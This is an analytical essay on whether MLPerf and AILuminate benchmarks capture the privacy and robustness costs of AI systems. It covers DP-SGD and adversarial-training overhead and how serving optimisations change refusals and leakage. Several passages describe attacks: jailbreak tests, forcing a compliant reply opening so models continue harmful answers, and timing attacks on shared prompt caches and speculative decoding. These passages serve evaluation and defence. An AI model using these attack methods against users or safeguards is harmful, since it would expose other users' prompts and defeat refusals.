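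In the privacy category of the jailbreak test, 85.2% of replies to plain prompts were safe, compared with 63.8% under attack. The evaluator judges whether each reply is harmful, but doesn't test for membership inference. A model could refuse every intrusive question about a patient and still reveal, through its loss on the patient's record, that the record was in its training data. A model trained with strong differential privacy could still get a poor grade, for example by explaining how to track down a stranger's home address.

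### A draft list of privacy risks from AI agents

MLCommons' newest work on privacy covers AI agents, which act for a user by reading email, booking appointments or using other software. On October 1, 2026, its Privacy and Confidentiality working group published the Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy. Rijo (2026), in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*, describes the taxonomy as a 15-page first draft that sorts 25 risks into five domains and includes a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the resulting harm.

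The working group argues that as chatbots give way to agents, the privacy risk moves "from what a model knows to what it does". Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant for a user and finds a message about their medical condition while checking their email for the date. If it mentions the condition in the booking notes, it has leaked private information, even if its reply to the user is just "Your table is booked for eight". An evaluator that reads only the reply would miss the leak. The group's stated goal is data minimisation, meaning an agent should use only the data it needs to do what the user wanted.

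This list of risks has no tests or scores yet. The group is collecting comments on the draft and aims to turn it into benchmarks in 2027. Those benchmarks would cover something rather different from the leakage that DP-SGD limits, although the working group is also developing ways to reduce how much sensitive data models memorise.

The draft may also be harder to fit into a test of the model alone than AILuminate's chat prompts are. What an agent reveals depends on the model, the tools the agent can use, what its software stores between tasks and who can read its logs, so two companies could run the same model and get different results. This is closer to MLPerf's situation than to AILuminate's, although the draft belongs to the AILuminate programme.

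### Whether a separate suite makes trust an afterthought

Kandakatla, who works on machine learning platforms at Ford Motor Credit Company, criticises the separation in *The Trust Tax of Privacy and Robustness*. The paper says the addition of AILuminate "only confirms that trust is treated as an afterthought" and calls for a "Trust" track within established benchmarks, where "trust" means privacy through DP-SGD and robustness through PGD adversarial training.

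The argument behind this is that companies design chips to do well on what MLPerf measures, so they concentrate on multiplying large matrices of low-precision numbers. DP-SGD's per-example gradients break those multiplications into many small operations that spend most of their time moving data, which leaves much of the chip idle. According to Kandakatla, cloud providers' automatic advisers may make this worse by responding to the idle capacity with a recommendation for a smaller machine, on which the job would take longer and might cost more. If MLPerf timed private and robust training, chip designers would have a reason to fix the problem, which a separate suite that grades chatbots does not give them.

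Kandakatla's measurements support part of this. On one NVIDIA V100 chip, both protections made training an image classifier three to four times slower or more expensive. But a test on a single type of chip can't show that MLPerf caused the slowdown. Ordinary training and inference consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, so chip makers would have had a good reason to speed those up even without MLPerf.

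MLCommons doesn't seem to have replied to Kandakatla, but one possible answer is that submitters in the closed division all run the same model. Their leakage and robustness scores would be nearly identical, so it makes more sense to test the model once than on every server.

There are also practical arguments for keeping AILuminate separate from MLPerf. AILuminate can test any chat model, including those that no hardware company would enter in MLPerf. Its tests also depend on secrecy. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts private and doesn't publish the exact wording of its jailbreak attacks, partly to avoid helping criminals. MLPerf relies on openness, so that anyone can download the data and code and repeat a result. Adding a secret jailbreak test to MLPerf would weaken either the test's secrecy or MLPerf's openness.

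"Afterthought" describes the timing fairly, since AILuminate arrived six years after MLPerf, but it describes the effort less fairly. The groups working on AI risk and reliability have drawn people from dozens of organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents the suite as the first comprehensive industry standard for assessing the risk and reliability of AI products.

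Still, the reply doesn't answer Kandakatla's main point. A model test can establish how private or robust a model is, but not how long each machine takes to produce it, which varies between machines. The added time and energy that protection requires belong in MLPerf by the same standard that admitted power, because they depend on the hardware, vary between submitters, and can be measured with MLPerf's existing clock and meters. However, submitters can measure power during an ordinary run, while measuring what DP-SGD or adversarial training adds requires a run with different rules.

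### Speed with the protections switched on

Neither suite currently measures how much time or power differentially private training takes. MLPerf times ordinary training and measures power on the same runs. AILuminate tests finished chat systems, regardless of how they were trained. A hospital couldn't use either suite to find out how long a given machine would take to train a scan model with ε = 3. It also couldn't use AILuminate to check the model's robustness, because the suite doesn't test models that analyse scans.

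The same problem arises when running a model. Goel and colleagues list guard models among the ways to reduce harm from jailbreaks. A guard model is a second model that checks prompts, replies or both. If a bank's chatbot server produces 10,000 tokens per second and a guard model takes up a fifth of its capacity, output drops to 8,000. If the guard has to read the whole reply before the customer sees any of it, the customer also waits much longer for the first word. MLPerf measures both output speed and this delay, but its language benchmarks run the model without a guard. AILuminate would measure any improvement in safety but not the slowdown.

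A company could therefore get a high speed in MLPerf with the guard off and a good grade in AILuminate with it on. Both results would be accurate, but no customer could get that speed and that level of safety at the same time. Readers can't solve this by matching model names across the two suites, because a name doesn't identify the exact version. The MLPerf entry might use 4-bit numbers, while the AILuminate entry might use 16-bit numbers and have filters around it.

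Goel and colleagues ask organisations that use the jailbreak benchmark to record the processor, memory, drivers and software libraries, in case auditors need to reproduce a result. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* recommends using the results in a cycle of setting targets, making fixes and testing again. An organisation that followed this advice would already have most of the information it needs to describe the machine, and would only have to add the speed.

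Benchmark designers in other fields have measured speed together with protection or reliability. In 2003, Marco Vieira and Henrique Madeira proposed a dependability benchmark for databases. It used the workload of TPC-C, the standard speed test for transaction processing. The tester ran the workload once normally and again while deliberately making mistakes that administrators make, such as shutting down the database or deleting a file. The results included the number of transactions per minute with and without these faults, the number of errors in the data, and the share of time the database was available. Buyers could use them to compare both the normal speed of databases and how well they withstood faults.

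Vieira and Madeira later proposed a way to compare the security of databases by the mechanisms each one offered. Both proposals drew attention from researchers, but neither seems to have become a standard part of the results database companies publish. A vendor with a fast database had little to gain from showing how the database performed during a failure.

SecureMark has done better commercially. It comes from EEMBC, an industry group that benchmarks small embedded processors. SecureMark-TLS measures how efficiently a chip performs the cryptography that a connected device, such as a smart thermostat, needs for a secure internet connection. Chip makers, including STMicroelectronics, quote their scores in product documents. They have a reason to, because chips with special circuits for encryption score higher.

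SecureMark measures only the overhead of the protection and never attacks the device. This works because the strength of a standard encryption method doesn't depend on which chip runs it, provided the implementation is correct. Similarly, DP-SGD's guarantee for an agreed ε and δ follows from the algorithm, so a benchmark could simply time the training. PGD adversarial training has no such guarantee. Two submitters could follow the same recipe and get models that differ in robust accuracy, so a benchmark would have to attack each finished model as well as time its training.

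## Speed optimisations that change privacy or robustness while accuracy stays the same

Every closed-division submitter in MLPerf's inference tests starts from the same weights, so a leakage or robustness score belongs in those tests only if it meets two conditions. Scores for submissions that follow the rules must differ by more than the test's random variation. The existing accuracy check must also not already detect the difference, because otherwise the new score would add nothing.

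Serving systems can change how a model behaves. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 commercial services running six open models with copies the company ran itself. Twenty-four services were less accurate by a statistically significant margin. The company says providers quantize weights, write their own low-level code, limit the length of replies and sometimes introduce bugs. The index measures only accuracy, on tasks such as calling software tools and finding facts in long documents. Whether privacy and robustness vary in the same way depends on the optimisation.

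### Quantization and refusals

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small number of permitted values. A common 4-bit method divides the weights into groups of 64 and spaces 16 values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group. If a group runs from −0.08 to 0.07, the permitted values are 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.02, which is one of billions of small errors in the model.

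A chat model's refusals may be especially sensitive to rounding errors because they depend heavily on the first few tokens of the reply. If rounding changes the opening from "I can't" to "Here is", the model usually goes on to comply with the request.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized copies of six open models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine copies, the quality of ordinary text rose or fell by no more than 2 points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample data to decide how to round. The largest drop in refusals was in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B. But across 22 copies in GGUF formats with roughly 4 to 8 bits per weight, refusals never changed by more than 3 points, according to the model that judged the replies.

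MLPerf might have rejected some of the nine copies. Kadadekar measured quality mainly by how closely the output resembled reference text, and the worst copy's score on one such measure rose by more than 8 points after quantization, which suggests that the measure is a poor guide to ability. MLPerf's checks on its reasoning models are harder to pass. For GPT-OSS 120B, MLCommons requires 82.92% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 84.68% on a set of coding problems. A badly damaged model would fail these checks, but one that had lost only its refusals could pass, since none of the questions would prompt a refusal.

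Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found smaller effects that went in both directions. The study compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized copies, giving each pair the same prompts. Let n be the number of prompts, b the number on which only the quantized copy complied, and c the number on which only the original did. Then:

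shift = (b − c) / n

churn = (b + c) / n

Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts in its original form and 34.8% at 4 bits, so the shift, or change in the overall rate of compliance, was about −10 points. Only the original complied on 54 prompts and only the 4-bit copy on 13, so the churn, or share of prompts on which the two copies behaved differently, was about 17%. If rounding had no overall effect, each of those 67 prompts would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split that uneven would happen less than once in a million tries.

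The 4-bit Llama was more robust to jailbreaks but no better at recognising harmful requests. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

Qwen2.5 3B, by contrast, became less robust in a different test, where Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. On 562 harmful requests, the share of continuations that a judge model rated harmful rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. The estimate from human labels was a rise of about 19 points, with an error range of 6 to 33. The third model, Qwen3 4B, didn't change significantly in either test.

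Kaya used 8-bit copies to estimate the random variation. In the test with a supplied opening, the copies' verdicts differed from the original's on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate moved by at most 1.2 points and no shift was statistically significant. Comparing individual answers would therefore make harmless rounding look like a safety problem. With 400 prompts, the margin of error on Llama's shift was about 4 points either way. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, a benchmark would need roughly 6,400 prompts to detect differences of 1 point.

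### Why two 4-bit copies can differ

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would change refusals as much as quantization did. The method was to subtract the original weights W from the 4-bit weights, which gives the rounding error E, and to build new models from it:

1. Shuffle the values in E, or replace them with random noise of the same size, and add the result to W.
2. Reverse the error by using W − E.
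3. Scale the error by using W + αE, with α as high as 2.

The particular pattern of rounding caused the shift. The shuffled and random errors changed compliance by up to several points, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the real error reversed the shift, and scaling the error changed the shift almost in proportion. At half the normal error, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, although the probability it gave to ordinary text had hardly changed.

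MLPerf submitters choose their own rounding methods, and that choice can change robustness even when the number of bits per weight is the same. Two copies of Qwen2.5 3B each used five bits per weight, including the extra numbers stored for each group of weights. The copy made with Apple's MLX software continued harmful replies 4.1 points more often than the original, while the copy made with llama.cpp showed no shift. Listing both as "4-bit" in a results table would hide this difference.

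MLPerf allows 4-bit formats. NVIDIA used its own, NVFP4, for its DeepSeek-R1 and Llama entries in Inference v5.1. AMD entered 4-bit results in the open division that round, though it said the results met all the closed division's requirements. In v6.0, AMD ran Llama 2 70B in a 4-bit format. Neither Kaya nor Kadadekar tested NVFP4 or models of that size. Larger models often tolerate rounding better, so the effects in MLPerf entries could be much smaller. Kaya tested MXFP4, a 4-bit format that some recent chips support directly, and found that it lowered Llama's compliance with jailbreaks by 16 points.

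Quantization doesn't have to weaken refusals. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantization preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. Developers can also repair refusals while quantizing. *Q-realign* (2026) combines 8-bit quantization with a correction for refusals damaged by fine-tuning. The corrected models had an average harmful score of 7.64%, about 5 points lower than the strongest alternative, with similar accuracy on the task they were fine-tuned for.

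MLPerf's closed division would probably not accept such a repair, because it bans retraining and supplies the calibration data. Supplying the data also has a safety benefit, because it stops submitters from calibrating on different data. *Q-resafe* (2025) describes tests in which the data used during quantization ranges from ordinary helpful text to harmful instructions with harmful answers.

### Quantization, robust accuracy and memorisation

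For image classifiers, rounding could affect robust accuracy more than ordinary accuracy. Suppose a classifier scores "tumour" above "healthy" by a margin of 5 on a clean scan. If rounding changes that margin by 0.3, the answer stays the same. But if an attacker's changes to the scan have already reduced the margin to 0.2, the same rounding can change the answer. Rounding could raise or lower the margin, so a quantized model might do better or worse under attack.

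Kaya's and Kadadekar's studies cover only language models, so they don't indicate how large this effect is for image classifiers. A careless test could also make a quantized model look more robust than it is. PGD uses the slope of the loss with respect to the input to find an attack, but a function that rounds its values is flat almost everywhere, so the attack may fail because it has no slope to follow.

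The effect on memorisation is uncertain too. Kaya measured only refusals and related behaviour, and Kadadekar lists privacy leakage among the things the safety tests didn't cover. The effect probably depends on how an attacker queries the model. Suppose a model has memorised a ten-digit phone number and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, it produces the full number about 90% of the time. If rounding lowers each probability to 0.90, that falls to 35%. But if the model always picks the most likely token, it still produces the number every time.

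A differential privacy guarantee, by contrast, survives quantization. Let M be the private training algorithm and Q any fixed way of rounding the finished model. For every set S of possible rounded models, let Q⁻¹(S) be the set of models that Q rounds into S. Then:

Pr[Q(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ Q⁻¹(S)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ Q⁻¹(S)] + δ

The last expression equals e^ε · Pr[Q(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ, so the rounded model has the same ε and δ as the original. The argument fails if the developer uses private training records to calibrate the rounding, because Q then depends on the data as well. Otherwise, quantizing the model cannot weaken the guarantee, so ε does not need to be measured again on every machine that runs it. Quantization could still change how much a model trained without such a guarantee actually leaks.

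### Pruning and sparsity

Pruning can remove single weights or whole blocks such as layers. Removing whole blocks gives a smaller model that runs faster on any hardware. Removing single weights leaves scattered zeros, known as sparsity, and saves time only if the chip can skip them.

The closed division doesn't allow pruning because, as NVIDIA's Dave Salvator told HPCwire (2022), "everybody has to do the same math". Submitters may use sparse arithmetic only where it gives the same result as dense arithmetic.

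Pruning methods usually remove the weights that matter least on a sample of ordinary data. Some of those weights may matter for refusals or memorised details, such as an address, that the sample never triggers. Pruning could therefore both weaken refusals and reduce memorisation. Developers often fine-tune the pruned model to recover its accuracy, as AMD did with its 405-billion-parameter Llama, and fine-tuning can change both properties again.

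Pruning therefore gives little reason to add a robustness score to the closed division. The case is stronger in the open division, because submitters there run different models and a good accuracy score doesn't show what else pruning has changed.

### Prompt caches shared between users

Prefix caching lets a server reuse the KV cache across conversations when a later prompt has the same beginning as an earlier one. If a server processes 10,000 tokens per second, a 20,000-token prompt takes two seconds, but only 0.2 seconds if the first 18,000 tokens are in the cache.

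Caching the beginnings of prompts should not change the answers, but the delay reveals whether someone has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. If different customers share the cache, one could learn something about what another has sent, while a customer with a separate cache learns nothing new.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used statistical tests on response times from real services to tell cached prompts from uncached ones. It detected caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. The response times also indicated that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for search, used a decoder-only design that the company had not made public.

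Gu and colleagues ran these audits in September and October 2024 and reported the results to the providers that October. Several providers changed how they shared caches before the paper appeared. Customers who share a cache can't read each other's prompts directly. They generally have to guess the text first, which is much easier for a standard form than for a personal letter.

Some services use a semantic cache, which reuses a stored answer when a new prompt has a similar meaning. An attacker may therefore need only an approximate guess at another user's prompt. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes an earlier attack that exploited such a cache to recover prompts similar to those of other users.

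MLPerf's newest benchmark, Endpoints v1.0, gives companies a strong reason to use prefix caching. According to NVIDIA, the median conversation length grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. The benchmark's business tasks also reuse the same instructions and tool definitions. NVIDIA lists prefix caching among the techniques that helped its systems.

The Endpoints checks compare the system's tool calls with reference values and test whether it can solve software problems. A system that shares a cache between customers would pass both checks, because sharing the cache doesn't change the answers. If the load generator acts as a single customer, that system could also get the same speed score as one that isolates customers.

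Isolation is a setting in the serving software. W&B's *Prefix caching*, a documentation page for a hosted model service, explains that the service caches prompts automatically and that customers can add a "cache salt" to isolate reuse. With a salt, two prompts share cached results only if their salts match as well as their opening text. Using different salts slows processing when customers' prompts start with the same long text, because the service can't reuse cached results between them.

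At least one speed benchmark outside MLPerf already prevents most cache sharing between simulated sessions. The testing tool AIPerf can put a different marker in each session's prompts, which NVIDIA says stops sessions from reusing each other's cached work. NVIDIA's *InferenceX AgentX MVP Benchmark*, a scenario for this tool, requires a marker at the start of each session's first message. The aim is presumably to measure speed realistically rather than to protect privacy. The marker doesn't test whether the server keeps customers' data separate, since it only makes their prompts different. But it shows that a benchmark can control cache sharing without inspecting the server's code.

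### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding doesn't reduce the main model's accuracy if it uses a suitable rule for accepting the predictor's tokens. But it makes the speed of the reply depend on the text, because tokens arrive in larger groups when the text is more predictable.

Suppose the predictor proposes three tokens at a time, as in MLPerf's DeepSeek-R1 test, and each has a probability a of passing if the ones before it passed. The main model adds one token of its own at each step, so the average number of tokens per step is:

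1 + a + a² + a³

That is about 2.95 for a = 0.8 and 1.25 for a = 0.2. If the service sends each group to the user as soon as it is ready, the size and timing of the groups reveal how predictable each part of the reply was. Encryption hides the words but may not hide this pattern.

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) studied the risk with medical chatbots, where even the topic of a question can reveal an illness. The pattern can help an observer recognise which of a set of known questions a user asked. In systems that take their proposed tokens from a store of documents, it can also leak some of the stored text.

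The timing signal is sometimes very weak. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) tested a model with 7 billion parameters and a predictor with 1.5 billion. For one simple question, timing revealed whether a guess about the first digit of a number was right with only 56.2% accuracy, which the paper reported was not a significant signal. Timing revealed more for other questions. A fair test would need a fixed set of questions, because the leak measured on one question is a poor guide to the leak on another.

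Switching off speculative decoding wouldn't remove all timing leaks. The attack in *Time Will Tell* uses the total number of tokens in a reply, which affects how long any model of this type takes to generate it. A tester would have to compare the leak with speculative decoding on and off to measure how much it adds.

An attacker can also use speculative decoding to slow a service down. *Speedbumps* (2026) studies inputs that make the main model reject more of the proposed tokens. In the example above, lowering a from 0.8 to 0.2 would cut the output per step by 58%, even if every answer remained correct. This is the robustness problem in this section closest to what MLPerf already measures, because it reduces tokens per second. But MLPerf wouldn't detect it, since its load generator sends only ordinary prompts.

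NVIDIA says it used a form of speculative decoding for a Qwen model in Endpoints. In the DeepSeek-R1 test, MLPerf allows the technique only with a fixed predictor and settings, so the pattern of accepted tokens should be similar across machines. Servers could still expose different amounts of this pattern to an outsider without changing their accuracy results. One server might send each group of tokens immediately, while another might release tokens at a steady rate, which hides more of the pattern but adds delay.

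### Batching

Servers process many users' requests in one batch because chips do large calculations more efficiently than small ones. MLPerf lets submitters choose the batch size, and much of the speed in its results depends on that choice.

A request can affect other requests in the same batch. A very long prompt may delay the next token for everyone in the batch, which gives other users a rough idea of how busy the server is. Batch size can also change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding, so the same prompt may get a slightly different answer when the server is busy.

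Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. If a server limits how many tokens an expert can process at once, one user's tokens may displace another's and directly change that user's reply. Servers without such a limit avoid this problem.

It is unclear how often these effects matter on commercial services. Kaya's 8-bit results are a rough guide to the effect of rounding. Very small numerical changes altered the verdict on up to a tenth of prompts without clearly changing the overall rate, even in a test designed to put replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing. Batching may similarly change individual refusals without making a model more or less safe on average. MLPerf's accuracy check would detect batching that made answers worse on average, but not one user's request affecting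 another's reply.

### Which effects meet both conditions

The case for a separate test is strongest for four-bit quantization and cache sharing. The evidence on quantization comes from small models, so the case would weaken if the large models in MLPerf still refused harmful requests after quantization. The main uncertainty about caching is how many services still share caches between customers.

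| Optimisation | Property affected | Size of effect | Visible to MLPerf? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | Refusal of harmful requests | Under 3 points in small models | No, but there is little to see |
| 4-bit quantization | Refusal of harmful requests | From 16 points less compliance with jailbreaks to 68 points fewer refusals of plain requests; often no clear change | Only if accuracy also falls |
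| 4-bit quantization | Robust accuracy and memorisation | Uncertain; could go either way | No |
| Quantization after private training | Differential privacy guarantee | None, if calibration uses no private data | Not needed |
| Pruning | Refusal, robust accuracy and memorisation | Uncertain; could go either way | Banned in the closed division; the open division measures only accuracy and speed |
| Shared prompt cache | Privacy of users' prompts | Sharing between users detected at seven providers in late 2024; several have since changed it | No |
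| Speculative decoding | Privacy of users' prompts | From almost no signal to a recognisable pattern, depending on the question | No |
| Speculative decoding | Speed under attack | 58% fewer tokens per step in the worked example | No, because the load generator sends only ordinary prompts |
| Batching | Independence of one user's replies from another's requests | Uncertain | Only if average accuracy falls |

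## What privacy and robustness protections cost in time, energy and accuracy

DP-SGD takes from about the same time as ordinary training to ten times as long, depending on the model and the software. PGD adversarial training with ten search steps should take roughly eight to eleven times as long as ordinary training, although there are faster versions. DP-SGD usually lowers accuracy too, and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

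### Why DP-SGD is slow

Ordinary training never works out the gradient of a single example. Consider a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. For example i, the layer has a list of inputs aᵢ, and the backward pass supplies a list gᵢ of how the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight between input j and output k is entry j of aᵢ times entry k of gᵢ. For a batch of 256 examples, the chip needs only the sum:

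total gradient = a₁g₁ᵀ + a₂g₂ᵀ + … + a₂₅₆g₂₅₆ᵀ

It computes this as one large matrix multiplication. For each weight, it does 256 multiplications and writes one number to memory.

DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient before adding it to the others. In the simplest implementation, the chip writes a separate gradient to memory for each example in a batch of 256. It does the same number of multiplications as in ordinary training but writes 256 times as many gradient values, so its arithmetic circuits spend much of their time waiting for memory.

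The separate gradients also take up a lot of memory. ViT-Base, a common image model, has 86.6 million parameters, so one gradient in 32-bit numbers takes about 346 megabytes and a hundred take about 35 gigabytes. That would nearly fill the memory of a 40-gigabyte GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual chip for training).

*FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces how this data moves. A GPU has a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic circuits and a much larger, slower one further away. A straightforward DP-SGD program computes the gradients and writes them to the slow memory. It reads them back to measure their lengths, reads them again to clip them, and writes out the clipped versions. Finally, it reads the clipped gradients to sum them and add the noise.

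Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, timed each part of a training step on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, with and without differential privacy. For the private training they used Opacus, a PyTorch library that is the most widely used for DP-SGD. A private step took 3.2 times as long as a non-private one. More than four-fifths of the extra time came from the backward pass, which went from 164 to 681 milliseconds.

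That test used the same number of images at a time for both methods. In practice, private training also has to process fewer images at a time, because the GPU could fit only 35 with Opacus, compared with 268 in ordinary training. Overall, Opacus took 2.6 to 3.2 times as long as ordinary training on vision transformers (a family that includes ViT-Base) and 4 to 8 times as long on ResNets. Making a ResNet wider increased the slowdown much more than making it deeper.

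### Why PGD adversarial training is slow

Each search step in PGD adversarial training takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, so ten steps and the weight update that follows take eleven of each. Ordinary training takes one of each per update.

The search needs gradients only for each layer's inputs, so a program can skip the weight gradients, which normally take about half the computation in a backward pass. Each search step then takes about two-thirds as much computation as an ordinary training step. With ten search steps and one training step, the total is 10 × 2/3 + 1, or about 7.7 ordinary steps.

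PGD's passes consist of the same large matrix multiplications as ordinary training, so they should keep the chip just as busy. Kandakatla attributes the overhead of both protections to poor use of the hardware, but that explanation fits DP-SGD much better than PGD.

### The trust tax study

Kandakatla calls the extra cost of these protections the "trust tax" and measured it on three tasks, using one NVIDIA V100 GPU:

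- classifying small photos from the CIFAR-10 dataset with ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters
- judging whether sentences are positive or negative with DistilBERT, a language model with 66.4 million parameters
- predicting sales at the Rossmann chain of shops with a tiny network of 2,400 parameters

The image and sales models trained for 120 epochs and the language model for 18. PGD used ten steps and could change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale. DP-SGD used Opacus with a clipping norm of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

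| Task | Protection | Cost relative to ordinary training | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | PGD | 4.07 times | 60.2% robust accuracy |
| Images | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 3.55 times | Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 56.4% |
| Sales | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 2.96 times | Prediction error rose by 31.2% |
| Text | PGD | About 1.0 times | No loss |

The robust accuracy was measured against the same ten-step attack used in training, and a stronger attack would probably lower it. The results don't include DP-SGD on text or PGD on sales.

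On the image task, strengthening privacy by lowering ε did not slow training further. Training took 3.55 times as long at ε = 8 and ε = 4, and 3.54 times as long at ε = 2. DP-SGD computes and clips the same gradients whatever the value of ε, and adding larger noise takes no longer. But stronger privacy did lower accuracy. The model classified 56.4% of the photos correctly at ε = 8, 53.3% when ε was halved to 4, and only 45.9% when it was halved again.

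Training time also stayed flat partly because the study ran every model for 120 epochs, however accurate it was. MLPerf would instead time each run until the model reached the quality target. With a target of 55%, only the ε = 8 model would have finished within 120 epochs. The others would have needed more training or might never have reached it.

Kandakatla calculated the monetary cost by multiplying time by a cloud price of $2.48 an hour, so it adds no information about overhead beyond the time figures. The energy figures come from the GPU's own power readings, taken once per training step, and leave out the rest of the server, which MLPerf's external meters include.

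### Problems with the study's numbers

The biggest puzzle is why PGD took only 4.07 times as long when the arithmetic suggests 7.7 to 11. One possible explanation is that ordinary training spent much of its time on something other than the model, such as loading images. Let c be the share of an ordinary run spent on forward and backward passes. Ten more full passes each way would then give:

1 + 10c = 4.07, so c ≈ 0.31

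With the faster search steps, c would be about 0.46. Either way, more than half of the ordinary run would have been spent on other work, so a machine that loaded data faster would show a much higher trust tax for both protections. Correcting for that other work would also mean that DP-SGD takes roughly 6.5 to 9 times as long as ordinary training, which is close to what other researchers have measured for Opacus on similar networks.

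However, the energy figures don't fit this explanation well. PGD multiplied both training time and energy use by 4.07, so the GPU drew about the same average power in both runs. If it had spent most of the ordinary run waiting for data, it should have drawn less power in that run. The attack may instead have involved less computation than the study describes. Three full search steps, for example, would give a ratio of 4.

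The text result is harder to believe. Ten search steps added almost nothing to the training time, which Kandakatla attributes to the small model and dataset. But the text model, DistilBERT, has about six times as many parameters as the ResNet-18 used for images. Even if adversarial training took 1.05 times as long as ordinary training, ten extra forward and backward passes per batch would fit only if those passes normally took up about 0.5% of a run. Kandakatla also doesn't explain what the attack changed in the text, where a limit of 8 brightness levels has no clear meaning. The result is best treated as weak evidence of how much time adversarial training adds for language models.

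On the sales task, Kandakatla excluded two ordinary runs because data-loading errors had stopped the model from learning properly. The study's other results are averages of three runs, so the ordinary figure apparently comes from a single run. Both the 2.96 times overhead and the 31.2% rise in error depend on that figure. A network with only 2,400 parameters barely uses the GPU's matrix circuits, so its slowdown probably comes from fixed work at each step, which would matter far less in a large model.

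Kandakatla acknowledges not testing faster methods for either protection, and presents the results as the overhead of the protections in standard software, not the lowest possible overhead. As a measurement of standard software, the DP-SGD result for images is believable, and it falls just below the range Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues found for ResNets.

### How much accuracy private training loses

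Other researchers have trained much more accurate private models on the same photos. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, list the results of De and colleagues, who used DP-SGD in 2022 without any outside data:

| ε | Kandakatla | De and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.9% | 65.9% | 20.0 points |
| 4 | 53.3% | 73.5% | 20.2 points |
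| 8 | 56.4% | 81.4% | 25.0 points |
| No privacy | 86.7% | Over 95% | Over 8 points |

De and colleagues got 56.4% at ε = 1, the same accuracy that Kandakatla got at ε = 8. De and colleagues used a different and generally more accurate network, which explains part of the gap. The best result is probably higher still. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, note that a later method beat De and colleagues by first training the network on randomly generated images. Most of the 30-point loss in the trust tax study therefore comes from the training recipe and could be avoided at ε = 8.

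Batch size is a large part of that recipe. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, and the total length of that noise after averaging is about:

noise length ≈ σC√d / B

Here d is the number of parameters and B is the batch size. With σ and C both set to 1, ResNet-18's 11.2 million parameters give a noise length of about 105 for a batch of 32 images, but only 0.13 for a batch of 25,000. The average clipped gradient can't be longer than 1. Noise partly cancels out over many steps, so training can still work when the noise is longer than the gradient, but it becomes much harder.

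Larger batches lose part of this benefit because each record enters a larger share of them, so σ has to rise to keep the same ε. They also take more computation per step. De and colleagues used large batches and processed several altered copies of each image, so their better accuracy probably came with a slowdown greater than the 3.55 times that Kandakatla measured. Because private training can partly trade time for accuracy, a slowdown is hard to interpret without the accuracy reached.

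Starting from a model trained on public data can almost eliminate the accuracy loss. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.2 1B to sort BBC news articles by topic. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 95.2% accuracy. DP-SGD gave 96.3% at ε = 9 and 94.1% at ε = 2, but only 67.1% at ε = 0.7. On a question-answering task, the private models at ε = 9 and ε = 2 did as well as the ordinary one. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so it would not protect someone's address if the original model had already memorised it.

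Medical images fall in between. For a dataset of small skin-lesion images, Rao and colleagues list DP-SGD results of 68.3% at ε = 1 and 72.6% at ε = 7.42, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training. Their own method does better but gives a weaker guarantee, because it protects only the images, not the diagnoses.

### Whether PrivacyBench measured a cost or a failure

The most dramatic figures on the effects of privacy protections come from *PrivacyBench* (Obiefuna, Oyeneye and colleagues, 2026), which studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changes in the model to a central server, which averages them. The test used three simulated organisations, five rounds of averaging and two NVIDIA T4 GPUs. It divided the data very unevenly among the organisations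 to imitate hospitals that see different kinds of patients.

Obiefuna and colleagues tested federated learning and differential privacy on brain scans for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. An ordinary ResNet-18 reached 98% accuracy after 9.8 minutes of training, and federated learning matched that accuracy in 11.4 minutes. Adding differential privacy reduced accuracy to 13% and increased training time to 235.6 minutes, about 24 times as long as ordinary training. On images of skin lesions, accuracy fell from 83% to 18%. The researchers conclude that federated learning and differential privacy are fundamentally incompatible.

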